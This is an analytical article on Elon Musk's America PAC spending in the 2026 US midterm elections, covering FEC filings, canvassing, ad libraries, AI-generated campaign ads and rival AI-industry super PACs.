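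America PAC had $50 million to spend, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, so the first report covered less than 2% of its money. Nearly all of the $50 million must have arrived over the summer, since the group had only $274,171 at the end of June. Reuters also cited a New York Times report that America PAC aimed to raise up to $120 million.

Almost 90% of the $800,475.74 went to Senate races. Martinez put the House total at nearly $90,000, with thousands of dollars each for several members from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York. According to Reuters, the largest sums were $247,595 to help Attorney General Ken Paxton in Texas, $170,224 to help Senator Susan Collins in Maine, and $105,675 to help Senator Jon Husted in Ohio. America PAC also spent more than $90,000 against Chris Pappas, a Democratic congressman running for the Senate in New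 Hampshire. That left roughly $100,000 or less for the Senate races in Iowa, Alaska and Michigan. Texas and Maine accounted for 52% of the total, and CBS News' *Elon Musk-backed super PAC reports $800,000 in first burst of midterm spending* described the money as going largely to those two states.

#### Support and opposition

Reuters and Martinez both described the Texas money as help for Paxton. The Washington Examiner reported that about $123,000 was for Paxton and another $123,000 paid for materials against James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, which together make up almost all of the $247,595. America PAC probably split the cost of material that compared the two men, as it seems to have done with a canvassing bill in David Valadao's 2024 race. A tracker that separated support from opposition would therefore have shown about half as much "for Paxton" as the Reuters and Martinez stories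 did, from the same filing.

America PAC spent at least $213,000 opposing Talarico and Pappas, a little over a quarter of the spending in the report. Pappas had not yet won the Democratic nomination. The primary was a week away, and America PAC was evidently confident enough in the polls to start spending against him early. It hoped to help the Republican John Sununu, a former senator running for his old seat.

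#### Printing, but not necessarily mail

Reuters reported that all of the spending was for "printing", which it took to mean direct mail, postcards, door hangers, canvassing literature, yard signs and similar items. Some of the money may therefore have supported the door-knocking program, even though no payment was labeled as canvassing.

#### Which candidates America PAC chose

Reuters pointed out that many of the Republicans sat on committees that matter to Musk's companies. Collins and Husted were on the Senate Appropriations Committee, which controls funding for some of SpaceX's biggest government contracts. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska was on the Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon. Several of the House members served on the armed services, foreign affairs or homeland security committees.

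This is a fair reason to ask about Musk's motives, but the simpler aim of keeping the Republican majorities would explain the list just as well, because the candidates were Republicans in close races. Paxton, who received the most help, was not in Congress and so had no committee seat. Reuters did not report any close race that America PAC skipped because the Republican had no useful committee seat, which would be better evidence about Musk's motives.

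### Growth in September and October

The Texas total grew almost tenfold in nine days. By September 11, America PAC had reported spending nearly $2.4 million to support Paxton and oppose Talarico, according to Texas radio station WBAP's *Musk-Backed PAC Adds $2.4M To Paxton Fight As GOP Spending Tops $12M* (2026).

Spending on House races also rose steeply. America PAC's October 5 report showed about $1.8 million in spending for the year across the six districts on its opening pages, or about $305,000 per district. A month earlier, the group had reported less than $90,000 for all House races combined.

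By October 21, America PAC had spent more than $500,000 to help Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York's 17th district. The local news site Gothamist reported that figure from federal disclosures, according to EconoTimes' *America PAC Spends More Than $500,000 to Support Mike Lawler* (2026). In the first report, Lawler's race was among those that had received only thousands of dollars.

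The table lists the latest of these figures for each race, grouped by state.

| State | Race | Reported spending | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Senate | Nearly $2.4 million | September 11 |
| Arizona | House, 1st and 6th districts | $699,487.26 | October 5 |
| New York | House, 17th district | More than $500,000 | October 21 |
| Maine | House, 2nd district | $339,482.06 | October 5 |
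| Maine | Senate | $170,224 | September 2 |
| Washington | House, 3rd district | $326,491.25 | October 5 |
| California | House, 22nd district | $264,407.87 | October 5 |
| Colorado | House, 8th district | $199,291.63 | October 5 |
| Ohio | Senate | $105,675 | September 2 |
| New Hampshire | Senate | More than $90,000 | September 2 |

These amounts add up to about $5.1 million, which is a minimum because the table leaves out many races and three of its four Senate figures date from before the main part of the campaign. The figure for one House district in Maine is a month newer than the figure for Collins's Senate seat, so comparing them doesn't show that America PAC cared more about the House race.

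For the same reason, the table can't show whether Senate races kept their nine-tenths share of the spending. The House races in the table total at least $2.3 million, so Senate spending would have had to reach about $18 million by mid-October to stay at the same proportion. America PAC could easily have spent that much with Musk's money, but the dated figures for individual races don't show that it did.

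#### Payees and types of spending

America PAC seems to have broadened its spending as the election approached. The first report listed only printing, but by October 5 the PAC was also paying for digital ads. In Lawler's district, the largest share of the $500,000 went to field work (identifying likely supporters and getting them to vote), and some went to digital ads.

If Lawler's race was typical, canvassing was America PAC's biggest expense, and a list of payees limited to Caliber Contact and IMGE, the two on the opening pages of the October 5 report, would leave out whoever did the canvassing. One district is not enough to establish that. Lawler's seat is in the suburbs north of New York City, where television advertising is expensive and houses are fairly close together, so America PAC may have relied on door-knocking there more than elsewhere. WIRED also mentioned payments for text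 messages, but the opening pages of the October 5 report list none.

The payment dates are also weak evidence of when the field work began. America PAC may have had canvassers going door to door in August with leaflets it had reported as printing expenses.

### Money raised and money spent

By October 14, America PAC had received $216 million from Musk for the election cycle, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* (Cameron, 2026) gives the same amount and says it was for field operations and turnout. This is by far the largest figure attached to America PAC in coverage of the midterms, but it measures Musk's contributions, not the group's spending on the races above. *Musk’s $446 Million Midterm Contributions Put Super PAC Power in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted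 the difference between contributions and spending just before the election.

America PAC probably spent some of the $216 million long before the midterm campaign started. Two-year cycle totals normally begin in January of the odd year, and an FEC table shows that the group took in $48,221,137 in 2025, disbursed $50,168,678, and ended the year with $275,108. It received another $2.1 million in the first half of 2026, mostly as services. Subtracting the receipts for both periods from the $216 million leaves about $166 million received between July 1 and October 14, well above the $120 million target reported in early September.

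The same table shows that America PAC disbursed $50.2 million in 2025, of which only $87,134 was for independent expenditures. Using total disbursements to measure the group's reported spending on federal candidates would therefore overstate it by about $50 million.

The gap between disbursements and independent expenditures is especially wide in an off year, because there are few federal candidates to support. Musk was also involved in that spring's Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and a super PAC's spending on a state race is a disbursement but not an independent expenditure. The gap was presumably narrower in the fall of 2026, but it would not have closed. Office rent, staff, voter data and text messages that remind Republicans to vote without naming a candidate all count only as disbursements. These costs could have been large for a group whose main job was turnout.

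The exact share for 2026 is harder to establish. Dividing the table's $5.1 million by the $166 million wouldn't give it, because the $5.1 million covers only some races and most of the figures behind it are older. Mesa's article gives the group's contributions, not its total independent expenditures. Guardrails Action's Musk Money Watch loads that total from FEC data each time the page is opened. The total can change with each new or amended filing, so any quoted figure needs a date.

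Mesa's reporting hints at how far America PAC's spending in Texas may have gone beyond the $2.4 million of early September. Mesa reported that Musk put more than $200 million into the state's Senate race, including $158 million through the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, and $10 million to another pro-Paxton group. Some of the remaining $32 million or more may have paid for America PAC's field campaign in Texas, which Mesa said the Republican Party depended on to turn out its voters. But Mesa does not break down the remainder, and parts of a field campaign may never be reported as independent expenditures for Paxton.

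### What the last filings added

On October 12, the New York Times reported that Musk had given more than $276 million to America PAC and other Republican organizations since the start of July, according to Political Wire's *Inside Elon Musk’s Midterm Rescue Mission for Republicans* (2026). The Times called the PAC's work a huge turnout operation.

A month after the vote, post-election filings disclosed what Musk had given since October 14. According to CNBC's account of the filings, summarized in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026), he paid America PAC another $37.8 million in two installments in the final weeks before the election and gave it $3.1 million in kind just afterward, then got $20 million back.

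The refund means that America PAC had at least $20 million it did not need for its bills, even though it had accepted $37.8 million so late in the campaign. The last installment may have come too late to use, or the group may have asked for more than its canvassers and vendors could handle. Either way, a tally of Musk's gifts overstates what the group spent.

America PAC took in about $166 million from July to mid-October and $40.9 million after that, and it refunded $20 million to Musk. That left about $187 million to spend on the midterms from July onward, counting the donated services and leaving aside any unpaid debts. Its independent expenditures can't have been much higher than that, and they were probably a good deal lower.

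News reports disagree about how much Musk gave in total. Bloomberg's total was $486 million, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), while Porter gives $515 million. The lower figure matches Mesa's count of $445.6 million through October 14 plus the late $40.9 million. The higher figure probably starts from a different count, since adding $40.9 million to the $474 million that Rogelberg (2026) reported the day after the vote, in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*, gives almost exactly $515 million. Mesa's count leaves out gifts to organizations that do not file with the FEC, which may explain the difference. Neither total seems to subtract the refund, and both include money for groups other than America PAC.

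### How the races ended

Cameron (2026) reported on November 4, in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, that Democrats had won both the House and the Senate. The three candidates who had received the most help in America PAC's first report all lost. Talarico beat Paxton in Texas, which Trump had carried by double digits two years earlier, and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1988. Collins and Husted lost their seats in Maine and Ohio. Democrats also won the Republican-held seat in Iowa, another state in the first report. The Alaska race was still undecided when Mesa's article came out.

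A Fortune headline alongside Rogelberg's article suggested that, with Collins gone, New England might have no Republicans in Congress for the first time since the 1850s. That would have required Sununu to lose in New Hampshire and Matt Dunlap to win Maine's 2nd district. America PAC had spent money on both races.

According to Porter, the BBC counted 106 candidates whom Musk had backed, of whom 44 (about 42%) lost. The count covers everyone Musk supported, including through other groups, so it is not America PAC's record.

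### Why the results do not measure the effect

Porter called Musk's midterm spending perhaps one of the most expensive failed political bets in history. That is a reasonable description of the outcome, since Musk spent heavily to protect Republican majorities and Republicans lost both. But the losses don't show that the mail, ads and canvassing had no effect on voters.

Groups like America PAC choose races that either side could win, because spending in a safe seat would be a waste. A super PAC that picks its targets well should therefore expect to lose many of them, and more than half in a bad year for its party. It may even spend the most where its candidate is in the most trouble. When America PAC began spending in Texas in August, Talarico had been narrowly ahead in the polls since mid-April, according to the Reuters story in The Standard. Paxton's defeat doesn't show that the spending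 hurt him or that it failed to help him.

If a turnout program adds 20,000 Republican votes in a state and the Republican loses by 100,000, the race counts as a loss even though the program worked. If the Republican was already going to win by 100,000 votes, the same program would be part of a victory without having changed the outcome. The result would depend on the program only in a race closer than 20,000 votes, and even then nobody could tell that from the result alone.

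Other groups also spent heavily. Mesa reported that advertising in the Texas race passed $500 million and that outside groups backing Paxton accounted for about $239 million of it. Talarico raised $64 million in the third quarter, and Paxton raised $18 million. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, reported $170.7 million in disbursements from October 15 to November 23, more than four times what Musk gave America PAC over roughly the same weeks. Cameron cites a CNBC count that another 22 super PACs, all formed in the last ten weeks of the campaign, spent about $637 million.

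In Texas, it is especially hard to separate the effect of America PAC's spending from that of Musk's other spending. His money paid for both the field campaign and much of the advertising for Paxton, and many voters would have encountered both, along with his posts on X. Some Democrats also used his involvement against Republicans. If those attacks persuaded anyone, America PAC's spending could have lost Republicans some votes even as its canvassing won others.

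Musk made a version of this argument himself at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, where he said that he felt foolish about the spending but that "maybe it would have been much worse without that". A disappointed donor has a motive to believe this, but neither the filings nor the election results can rule it out.

Winning may not have been the only aim. An expert on political spending told Rogelberg that such money also affects which issues politicians talk about. A candidate who lost could still have spent the campaign talking about issues Musk cared about. That influence would be even harder to measure than the effect on votes.

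To measure the effect on turnout, researchers would need to compare the voters America PAC contacted with similar voters it didn't contact, ideally chosen at random. The filings don't identify the voters it contacted. America PAC presumably has its own contact lists, but they may be inaccurate, since some of its paid canvassers in 2024 claimed visits they had never made.

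## What the filings leave out, and which other records help

America PAC's periodic reports cover every disbursement, so WIRED was roughly right about them when it wrote that the PAC's filings list all of its payments for ads, mailers and texts. But a daily tracker has to rely mostly on 24/48-hour reports, which cover only messages urging a vote for or against a federal candidate. Neither kind of report includes the ads themselves or the money Musk gave to other groups. Other public records fill some of these gaps.

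### Ads that ask people to register

In August 2026, before America PAC had reported any spending on midterm candidates, NBC News found its ads in Meta's data on political advertising. The ads ran in Maine, Michigan and New Hampshire and urged people to register to vote, according to the NBC passage that Political Wire quotes. America PAC aimed them at specific lists of people. Some ads were generic reminders that the state's Senate race could decide control of the Senate.

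A generic registration ad is not an independent expenditure, even if the sponsor shows it only to likely Republican voters. The definition depends on what the ad urges people to do, and a generic registration ad doesn't urge them to vote for a particular candidate. An ad that added "and vote for Susan Collins" would qualify.

America PAC does not seem to have reported the August digital ads as independent expenditures, at least at first. Its September 2 report, which covered the second half of August, listed only printing. America PAC had already passed the $10,000 reporting threshold in all three Senate races. It had spent $170,224 in Maine, and News From The States lists $91,458.50 for New Hampshire and $25,605 for Michigan. If the digital ads had urged a vote for or against a Senate candidate, they should therefore have been in the report too. Most likely, America PAC treated the ads as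 ordinary costs.

A later report could still have added the digital ads that ran in August. Schedule E entries include distribution dates, so anyone can check the entries for the three races. The periodic report due on October 15 should list the payments either way. But America PAC doesn't have to match an ordinary disbursement to a race, so a reader might find a payment to a digital agency without learning that it bought registration ads in Maine.

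Meta's ad library was therefore the better record of these ads. It gave reporters the wording and the states within weeks, though only an approximate cost.

In 2024, America PAC spent more than $800,000 on digital ads encouraging people in battleground states to register to vote through its own website, according to CNBC reporting summarized by Quartz. That is about as much as it disclosed in its entire first report of independent expenditures in 2026. The ads ran on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Sending people to its own website could also have given America PAC their contact details to use later for mail, texts and canvassing. An ad library shows the ad but not what the sponsor does with the responses.

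Text messages that only remind people to vote are harder to trace, because the platforms' ad libraries don't cover them. The public has to rely on recipients who share them.

### Canvassing, alone or with a campaign

WIRED's description does not mention door-knocking, and leaving it out would have made a large difference in 2024. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's PAC helped Republicans get a majority in Congress* (2025) found from FEC reports that America PAC spent $19.2 million on 18 Republicans in close congressional races during the last six weeks of that campaign. In almost every race, most of the money went to field operations. Only the Alaska race had no in-person work, and America PAC paid for direct mail and digital media there instead. A tracker limited to ads, mailers and texts would have shown all of the Alaska spending but less than half of the spending in most other races.

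In March 2024, the FEC said that super PACs may coordinate canvassing with campaigns. It did so in an advisory opinion, which is its written answer to a group that asks how the law applies to its plans. An independent expenditure can't involve coordination, so a super PAC presumably wouldn't report coordinated canvassing on Schedule E. The spending would instead appear in its next periodic report as an ordinary disbursement, perhaps without a candidate's name.

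Suppose a super PAC pays $200,000 in early October to send canvassers to Republican households in a House district. If it chooses the households itself, it has to report the spending within 48 hours. If the candidate's campaign helps choose them, the public may not learn of the payment until the periodic report on October 22, or until December if the super PAC pays after October 14. The canvassers could knock on the same doors and use the same script in both cases. Super PACs don't have this choice with mail, because they may not plan it with a campaign.

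America PAC seems to have reported at least some of its 2026 canvassing as independent spending, since Gothamist found the field work for Mike Lawler in federal disclosures. Lawler told Bloomberg he had no direct contact with America PAC during his 2024 campaign, when it spent $1.7 million on his race. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said he had not known about the $860,000 it spent to help him. Both accounts are consistent with independent spending, but candidates may not know everything their staff and consultants discuss.

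A super PAC's vendors can help show what it bought and whether it coordinated with a campaign. News From The States reported that Red Maverick Media, the main direct-mail firm for Susan Collins's campaign, received four payments from America PAC for the Maine Senate race in late August. A campaign's FEC reports list its vendors, so anyone can compare them with a super PAC's payees. Here, the overlap suggests that the "printing" in Maine was probably mail rather than yard signs or door hangers. The campaign and the super PAC could also have learned about each other's plans through the firm, but sharing a vendor doesn't prove that they did, because a firm can keep the staff who work for each client apart.

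### Staff, data and other overhead

Spending on staff, rent and voter data appears only in periodic reports, so a tracker that uses 24/48-hour reports understates the cost of America PAC's campaign. The understatement may have been fairly small in 2026. On Election Day, Oligarch Watch, a newsletter very critical of Musk, reported that America PAC had disclosed spending more than $171 million on over 40 races in at least 17 states (Ecarma, 2026, *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop*). That amount presumably consists of independent expenditures, since Ecarma gives it together with a count of races.

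Ecarma also reports that Musk had contributed $216 million to America PAC. The $45 million difference is a poor measure of overhead, because the $216 million includes money that America PAC spent in 2025 and leaves out what Musk gave after October 14.

A better comparison is with the roughly $187 million that America PAC had available for the midterms from July onward, after the refund to Musk. Independent expenditures made up at least nine-tenths of that money, leaving about $16 million for everything else. This is an estimate, partly because Schedule E includes bills a committee hasn't yet paid.

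Nine-tenths is a high share for a group that concentrated on turnout. It suggests that America PAC reported most of its canvassing on Schedule E instead of treating it as a general cost. The Schedule E payments probably include some overhead too, since a canvassing firm's bill has to cover its managers, software and profit.

### State races

America PAC advertised in Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, and NBC described its August 2026 registration ads as its first significant advertising since then. The payments should appear in America PAC's periodic reports, though not as independent expenditures. Wisconsin's campaign finance records show what the PAC spent on the race.

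The previous year's Wisconsin election matters to anyone trying to measure Musk's "overall influence", WIRED's phrase, though a tracker of the midterms could reasonably leave it out. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Said He’d Stop Political Spending* notes that his spending there was unsuccessful and that he then said he would pull back from politics. That history makes the low level of activity in America PAC's filings for early 2026 easier to understand.

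### Musk's gifts to other groups

America PAC received a little less than half of the political money that Musk is known to have given. *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times count of $474 million in disclosed gifts since January 1, 2025. The newspaper combined FEC filings with state records and the reports that some political groups file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

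| Recipient | Amount | Share of total | Where to look for the gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| America PAC | $216 million | 46% | America PAC's periodic reports |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | 35% | The fund's periodic reports |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | 6% | The fund's periodic reports |
| Other Republican groups and candidates | $44 million | 9% | The recipients' FEC or IRS filings |
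| State efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin | $16 million | 3% | Mostly state records |

The 46% share is approximate because the federal records counted end on October 14, while other records may end on different dates. Adding the $40.9 million that Musk gave America PAC after October 14 would raise its share to about 50%, and then subtracting the $20 million refund would lower it to about 48%.

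The New York Times also published a lower count of $445.6 million. According to *Megadonantes de las Midterms 2026* (Zdun and Schleifer, 2026), a Spanish-language presentation of the newspaper's data, that count begins on November 5, 2024, eight weeks before the $474 million count, but excludes state committees that are not registered with the FEC. State efforts account for about $16 million of the $28.4 million difference, and groups that file with the IRS may account for the rest.

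America PAC's filings would have given an especially incomplete picture of Musk's role in Texas. According to Stanciuc, the New York Times found that Musk had given about $212 million to support Ken Paxton, including America PAC's disclosed spending. Most of that money went to the Senate Leadership Fund. Associated Press' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) also reports a $10 million gift to Lone Star Liberty PAC, another group that supported Paxton. Subtracting those gifts leaves between $34 million and $44 million for America PAC, depending on how much of the Senate Leadership Fund money counts toward Texas. A tracker that followed only America PAC would have shown about a fifth of Musk's support for Paxton, or less.

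Adding the Senate Leadership Fund's filings to a tracker would help, but the fund has many donors, and its Schedule E entries don't show whose money paid for a particular ad. Counting all of its Texas spending as Musk's would include other donors' money. Counting only his gifts to the fund avoids this, but then someone has to judge which race each gift was meant for.

Earlier in the year, a New York Times analysis cited by Gizmodo ranked Musk third among midterm donors, behind the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the financier George Soros. By October 12, he was the biggest known donor, according to the Associated Press.

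The $474 million is almost certainly too low, as the New York Times acknowledged, because Musk also donated to groups that don't publicly identify their donors, known as dark-money groups. These include many 501(c)(4)s, which are "social welfare" nonprofits that may engage in politics. No routine public filing would reveal the full amount, so it would have to come from Musk, the recipients, a court case or a leak.

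### What ad libraries show

The filings also show very little about what America PAC told voters. In early September, the PAC launched ads attacking Democratic Senate candidates in four competitive races over transgender athletes, gender-transition care and related issues, according to Axios' *Musk's PAC goes big on trans attack ads* (2026). Axios described the ads as part of an operation to turn out Republicans. Schedule E entries for the ads don't have to include their subject.

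Ad libraries help because they include the ads. The Social Media Lab at Toronto Metropolitan University runs a tool that organizes Meta's data, and the lab's *PoliDashboard* explains what the data contain. Users can see which Facebook pages an advertiser funds, how many ads it runs each day, examples of the ads, and the ages, genders and locations of the people who saw them. The data also include impressions, the number of times an ad appeared on a screen.

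Meta gives spending and impressions for the United States only as ranges. PoliDashboard adds up the lower ends, so its total for an advertiser is a minimum. The uncertainty can be large when an advertiser runs many inexpensive ads. If Meta listed 500 ads at between $100 and $499 each, the true total could be anywhere from $50,000 to $249,500, and PoliDashboard would show $50,000.

Spending figures in an ad library are hard to match to those in an FEC filing. The $41,204.11 that America PAC reported for digital media in Matt Dunlap's race may cover more than ad space, while Meta's figure would cover only ad space on Meta's own services.

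The library also shows more about who saw an ad than about why the sponsor chose them. NBC could tell from Meta's data that the registration ads went to specific lists of people, but that doesn't show who was on the lists or how America PAC compiled them. If most viewers of an ad were men over 55, America PAC may have asked for that audience, or its list may have contained many older men.

Google's library covers ads on YouTube and Google's other services, so a full search means checking each company's library separately. That search would still miss ads that other companies sell on streaming services. A library of paid ads on X would also leave out Musk's own posts there. On the Friday before the election, for example, he wrote that Democrats would "execute their plan to end democracy in America" if they gained control. That post was presumably not a paid ad, so it wouldn't appear in an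 ad library or in America PAC's filings.

#### Ads made with AI

An ad library can reveal America PAC's use of AI-generated material, which Schedule E has no field for reporting. Ecarma found a Facebook ad depicting Manny Rutinel, a Democratic House candidate in Colorado, with a sign that called him a "Radical", next to a hammer and sickle. In two Pennsylvania House races, America PAC used identical AI-generated footage of looted and abandoned businesses against the Democrats Bob Brooks and Janelle Stelson. The footage carried the small-print label "Generated with synthetic media".

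The Rutinel ad carried fine print stating that it had been edited and showed speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". This wording closely follows a notice that Colorado law prescribes for such ads, so Ecarma went too far in treating it as an admission that America PAC intended to deceive voters. The notice shows that America PAC considered the law relevant to the ad. It doesn't establish whether the image misled anyone, and many viewers may see a sign reading "Radical" beside a Soviet symbol as an obvious caricature.

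Other ads that Ecarma found in Meta's library matter more for their targeting than for their images. One in Michigan told viewers, "You haven't voted yet. We know." It warned that their neighbors would find out if they didn't vote against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee. Public voter records show whether a person has voted, though not for whom, so America PAC could have aimed the ad at people who had not yet returned a ballot. Meta's library doesn't show whether the people who saw the ad had already voted.

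Ecarma argues that AI helped America PAC reach dozens of races by making ads cheaper and faster to produce. This is plausible, but the article gives no production costs to support it. If it is true, spending will become a weaker guide to how many different messages a group sends, since the same budget can pay for many more versions of an ad. Meta's ranges would also become less useful, because more small ads make the total more uncertain.

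The best available count of AI-made political ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks election advertising. As of May, it had found $19.7 million in spending on 33 such ads during the election cycle (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). By October 11, it had found more than $137 million on 220 videos, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of that spending.

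Both counts are probably too low. The researchers look for AI disclaimers, follow news reports and watch for deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. They could easily miss an unlabeled AI image of an empty street, and the federal government and many states don't require labels. The share of known AI ads with a disclaimer fell from 48% in May to less than 30% in October. Sponsors may have become less open about using AI, but the researchers may also have become better at finding unlabeled ads. In May, they had only just begun their own review of ads for signs of AI.

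The October count covers videos, so it probably leaves out still images like the one of Rutinel. An AI-generated picture on a postcard would be even harder to count, because it wouldn't appear in an ad library or a television monitoring service.

### Advertising totals without mail

News stories about the cost of the midterms often rely on estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project analyzes AdImpact's data, and its totals include ads on broadcast television, cable, satellite, radio, connected television (video streamed to a television set) and digital services such as Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. The list does not include mail, text messages or canvassing.

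The Wesleyan Media Project doesn't explain why mail is missing, but the likely reason is that nobody can monitor it the way they monitor television. A tracking company would need recipients in every district to send in their postcards, and would still have to guess how many the sender had printed.

FEC filings are better for tracking mail spending because they contain the amount America PAC reported paying, even if the listed purpose is only "printing". AdImpact's data is better for seeing where and when ads ran. Adding the two totals can double-count digital ads, since the same ad can appear in both.

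Leaving out mail and canvassing can distort the comparison between parties as well as the total. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) counted $89.15 million in advertising in the Texas Senate race from October 12 to 25, a third of it for the Democratic side. That figure would not include America PAC's canvassing and mail for Paxton. Democrats had field campaigns and mail too, so their share of all spending could be higher or lower than a third.

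The published totals for the whole election also differ by billions of dollars:

| Source | Total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wesleyan Media Project, October 29 | More than $7 billion | Ad spending so far in the election cycle |
| TIME, October 19 | More than $10 billion | Midterm ad spending so far |
| Kinetiq, September 25 | $11.96 billion | Forecast for all of 2025 and 2026 |

The TIME figure comes from *Midterm Ad Spending Has Surpassed $10B* (Greene, 2026). The forecast comes from *How the Political Ad Wars Are Unfolding Right Now* (Greenwood, 2026), which reports on the work of Kinetiq, another ad-tracking company. Kinetiq's total is higher partly because it includes ads that had not yet run. The most likely reason for the gap between the other two totals is that they count different elections. The Wesleyan Media Project's May report counted races for Congress and governor,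 while a broader total could include races for state legislatures and judgeships, as well as ballot measures. Timing can't explain the gap, since the smaller total is ten days newer.

The same caution applies to percentages. Greenwood reports that Republican super PACs and other outside groups had put about 14% of their ad budgets into digital advertising, compared with 26% for Democratic ones. Digital made up 27.6% of the first eight entries in America PAC's October 5 report, but the rest was for printing, which Kinetiq's ad budgets probably don't include. The 27.6% therefore doesn't show that America PAC spent an unusually large share on digital ads for a Republican group.

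AdImpact's data also list an ad's sponsor but not the donors behind it. Lone Star Liberty PAC was on the Wesleyan Media Project's list of the 25 biggest advertisers in mid-May, having spent $2.25 million on the Texas Senate race over two weeks. Musk's name was not on that list, and he gave the group $10 million only after the start of July. The Wesleyan Media Project works with OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, to add information about how fully outside groups disclose their donors.

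### Super PACs formed just before the vote

Some super PACs form so late in a campaign that voters can't find out who paid for their ads until after the election. The 22 late-created groups that CNBC counted in 2026 spent about $637 million, an average of $29 million each. Both parties used the tactic, but Republican-linked groups had spent about twice as much as Democratic ones by October 31, according to the CNBC passage quoted by Political Wire. If that ratio held for the whole $637 million, Republican-linked groups spent roughly $425 million.

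A super PAC that formed as late as early September and raised its money that month still had to name its donors in October. But a group could keep its donors' names out of its reports until December 3 by ordering ads on credit and collecting the money for them after October 14.

The 24-hour reporting period began on October 15, so the public learned about spending fastest in the same weeks when new donors could stay unnamed. A tracker could have shown within a day or so that a new super PAC had spent $5 million against a Senate candidate, but not who had provided the money.

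This was less of a problem with America PAC, because Musk was widely known to be its main donor, but the amounts still came out late. The Associated Press reported on October 12 that he had given it $76 million since July, and the PAC's spokesperson confirmed the figure. The filings through October 14 imply that he had given about $166 million since July. If the $76 million covered only donations through the end of September, as the timing of the filing deadline suggests, Musk gave roughly $90 million in the first two weeks of October. The 24/48-hour reports from those weeks would have shown America PAC's spending but not its donations.

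Other groups' finances also became clearer only after the vote. Filings released on December 3 showed that President Trump's super PAC had spent $471 million and had almost nothing left, according to the New York Times passage in Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026).

Musk does not appear to have given directly to late-created super PACs in the final weeks, because his gifts to America PAC account for nearly all of the increase in his total after October 14. But super PACs can give to one another, so money he had given to a larger group could have reached a new one. The new group's December report would then name the larger group as its donor, and a reader would need the larger group's filings to find out who funded it. If the donor was a 501(c)(4), there might be no public list of its funders.

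## AI-industry super PACs outside the tracker

Two rival networks of super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms, hoping to shape how the United States regulates artificial intelligence. Both passed money between committees before buying ads, and both have ties to a 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to name its donors. WIRED's tracker probably left them out, but WIRED covered the larger network, Leading the Future, in a separate article after the election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites that article.

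The networks sometimes spent in the same races as America PAC. In Colorado's 8th district, America PAC wanted to keep the Republican Gabe Evans in office. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks political money from the crypto and AI industries, reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the Public First network spent about $600,000 against Evans, who lost. America PAC's filings do not include that spending.

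### What the two networks want

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That total comes from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat. Leading the Future funds two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, the tracker with no named author, also lists Joe Lonsdale, an early donor to America PAC, as a backer.

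Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) funded partly by the AI company Anthropic, is on the other side. It supports three super PACs: Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws. Its stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China take the lead in AI, or make it harder to bring AI's benefits to the world. A company usually offers the same AI model nationwide, so under separate state laws it would have to satisfy every state, and the strictest state could in effect set the rules for all of them. One of the network's early ads warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story.

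Public First Action wants safety standards, more openness from AI companies, and protection for whistleblowers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. It opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Congress has moved slowly on AI, so blocking state laws first could leave few rules in place for years. Anthropic (2026) argues that transparency alone isn't enough because the most powerful models are advancing too quickly. It wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose fines, and block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

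Both sides say they want the United States to stay ahead of China, and Leading the Future also talks about national safeguards. They mainly disagree about how strict national rules should be and whether states may go further. They also have commercial reasons to fight, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff, and investors. White told NPR that the political conflict mirrors that competition.

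### Meta and the state races

Meta's own political groups work mostly in state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that they had spent $1.9 million by June 22, through Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. It also lists two Meta committees as dormant at the time: American Tech Excellence, with $45 million, and META California, with $20 million. Meta and Google were also backing another super PAC focused on California's legislature, according to WYSU.

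A tracker that uses only FEC data would miss most of this, because committees report spending on state races to state agencies. The site, whose author is unidentified, therefore also used records from the Texas Ethics Commission and the Illinois State Board of Elections. Those records allowed it to list, for example, about $60,000 that Making Our Tomorrow spent on mailers in four Illinois races in March.

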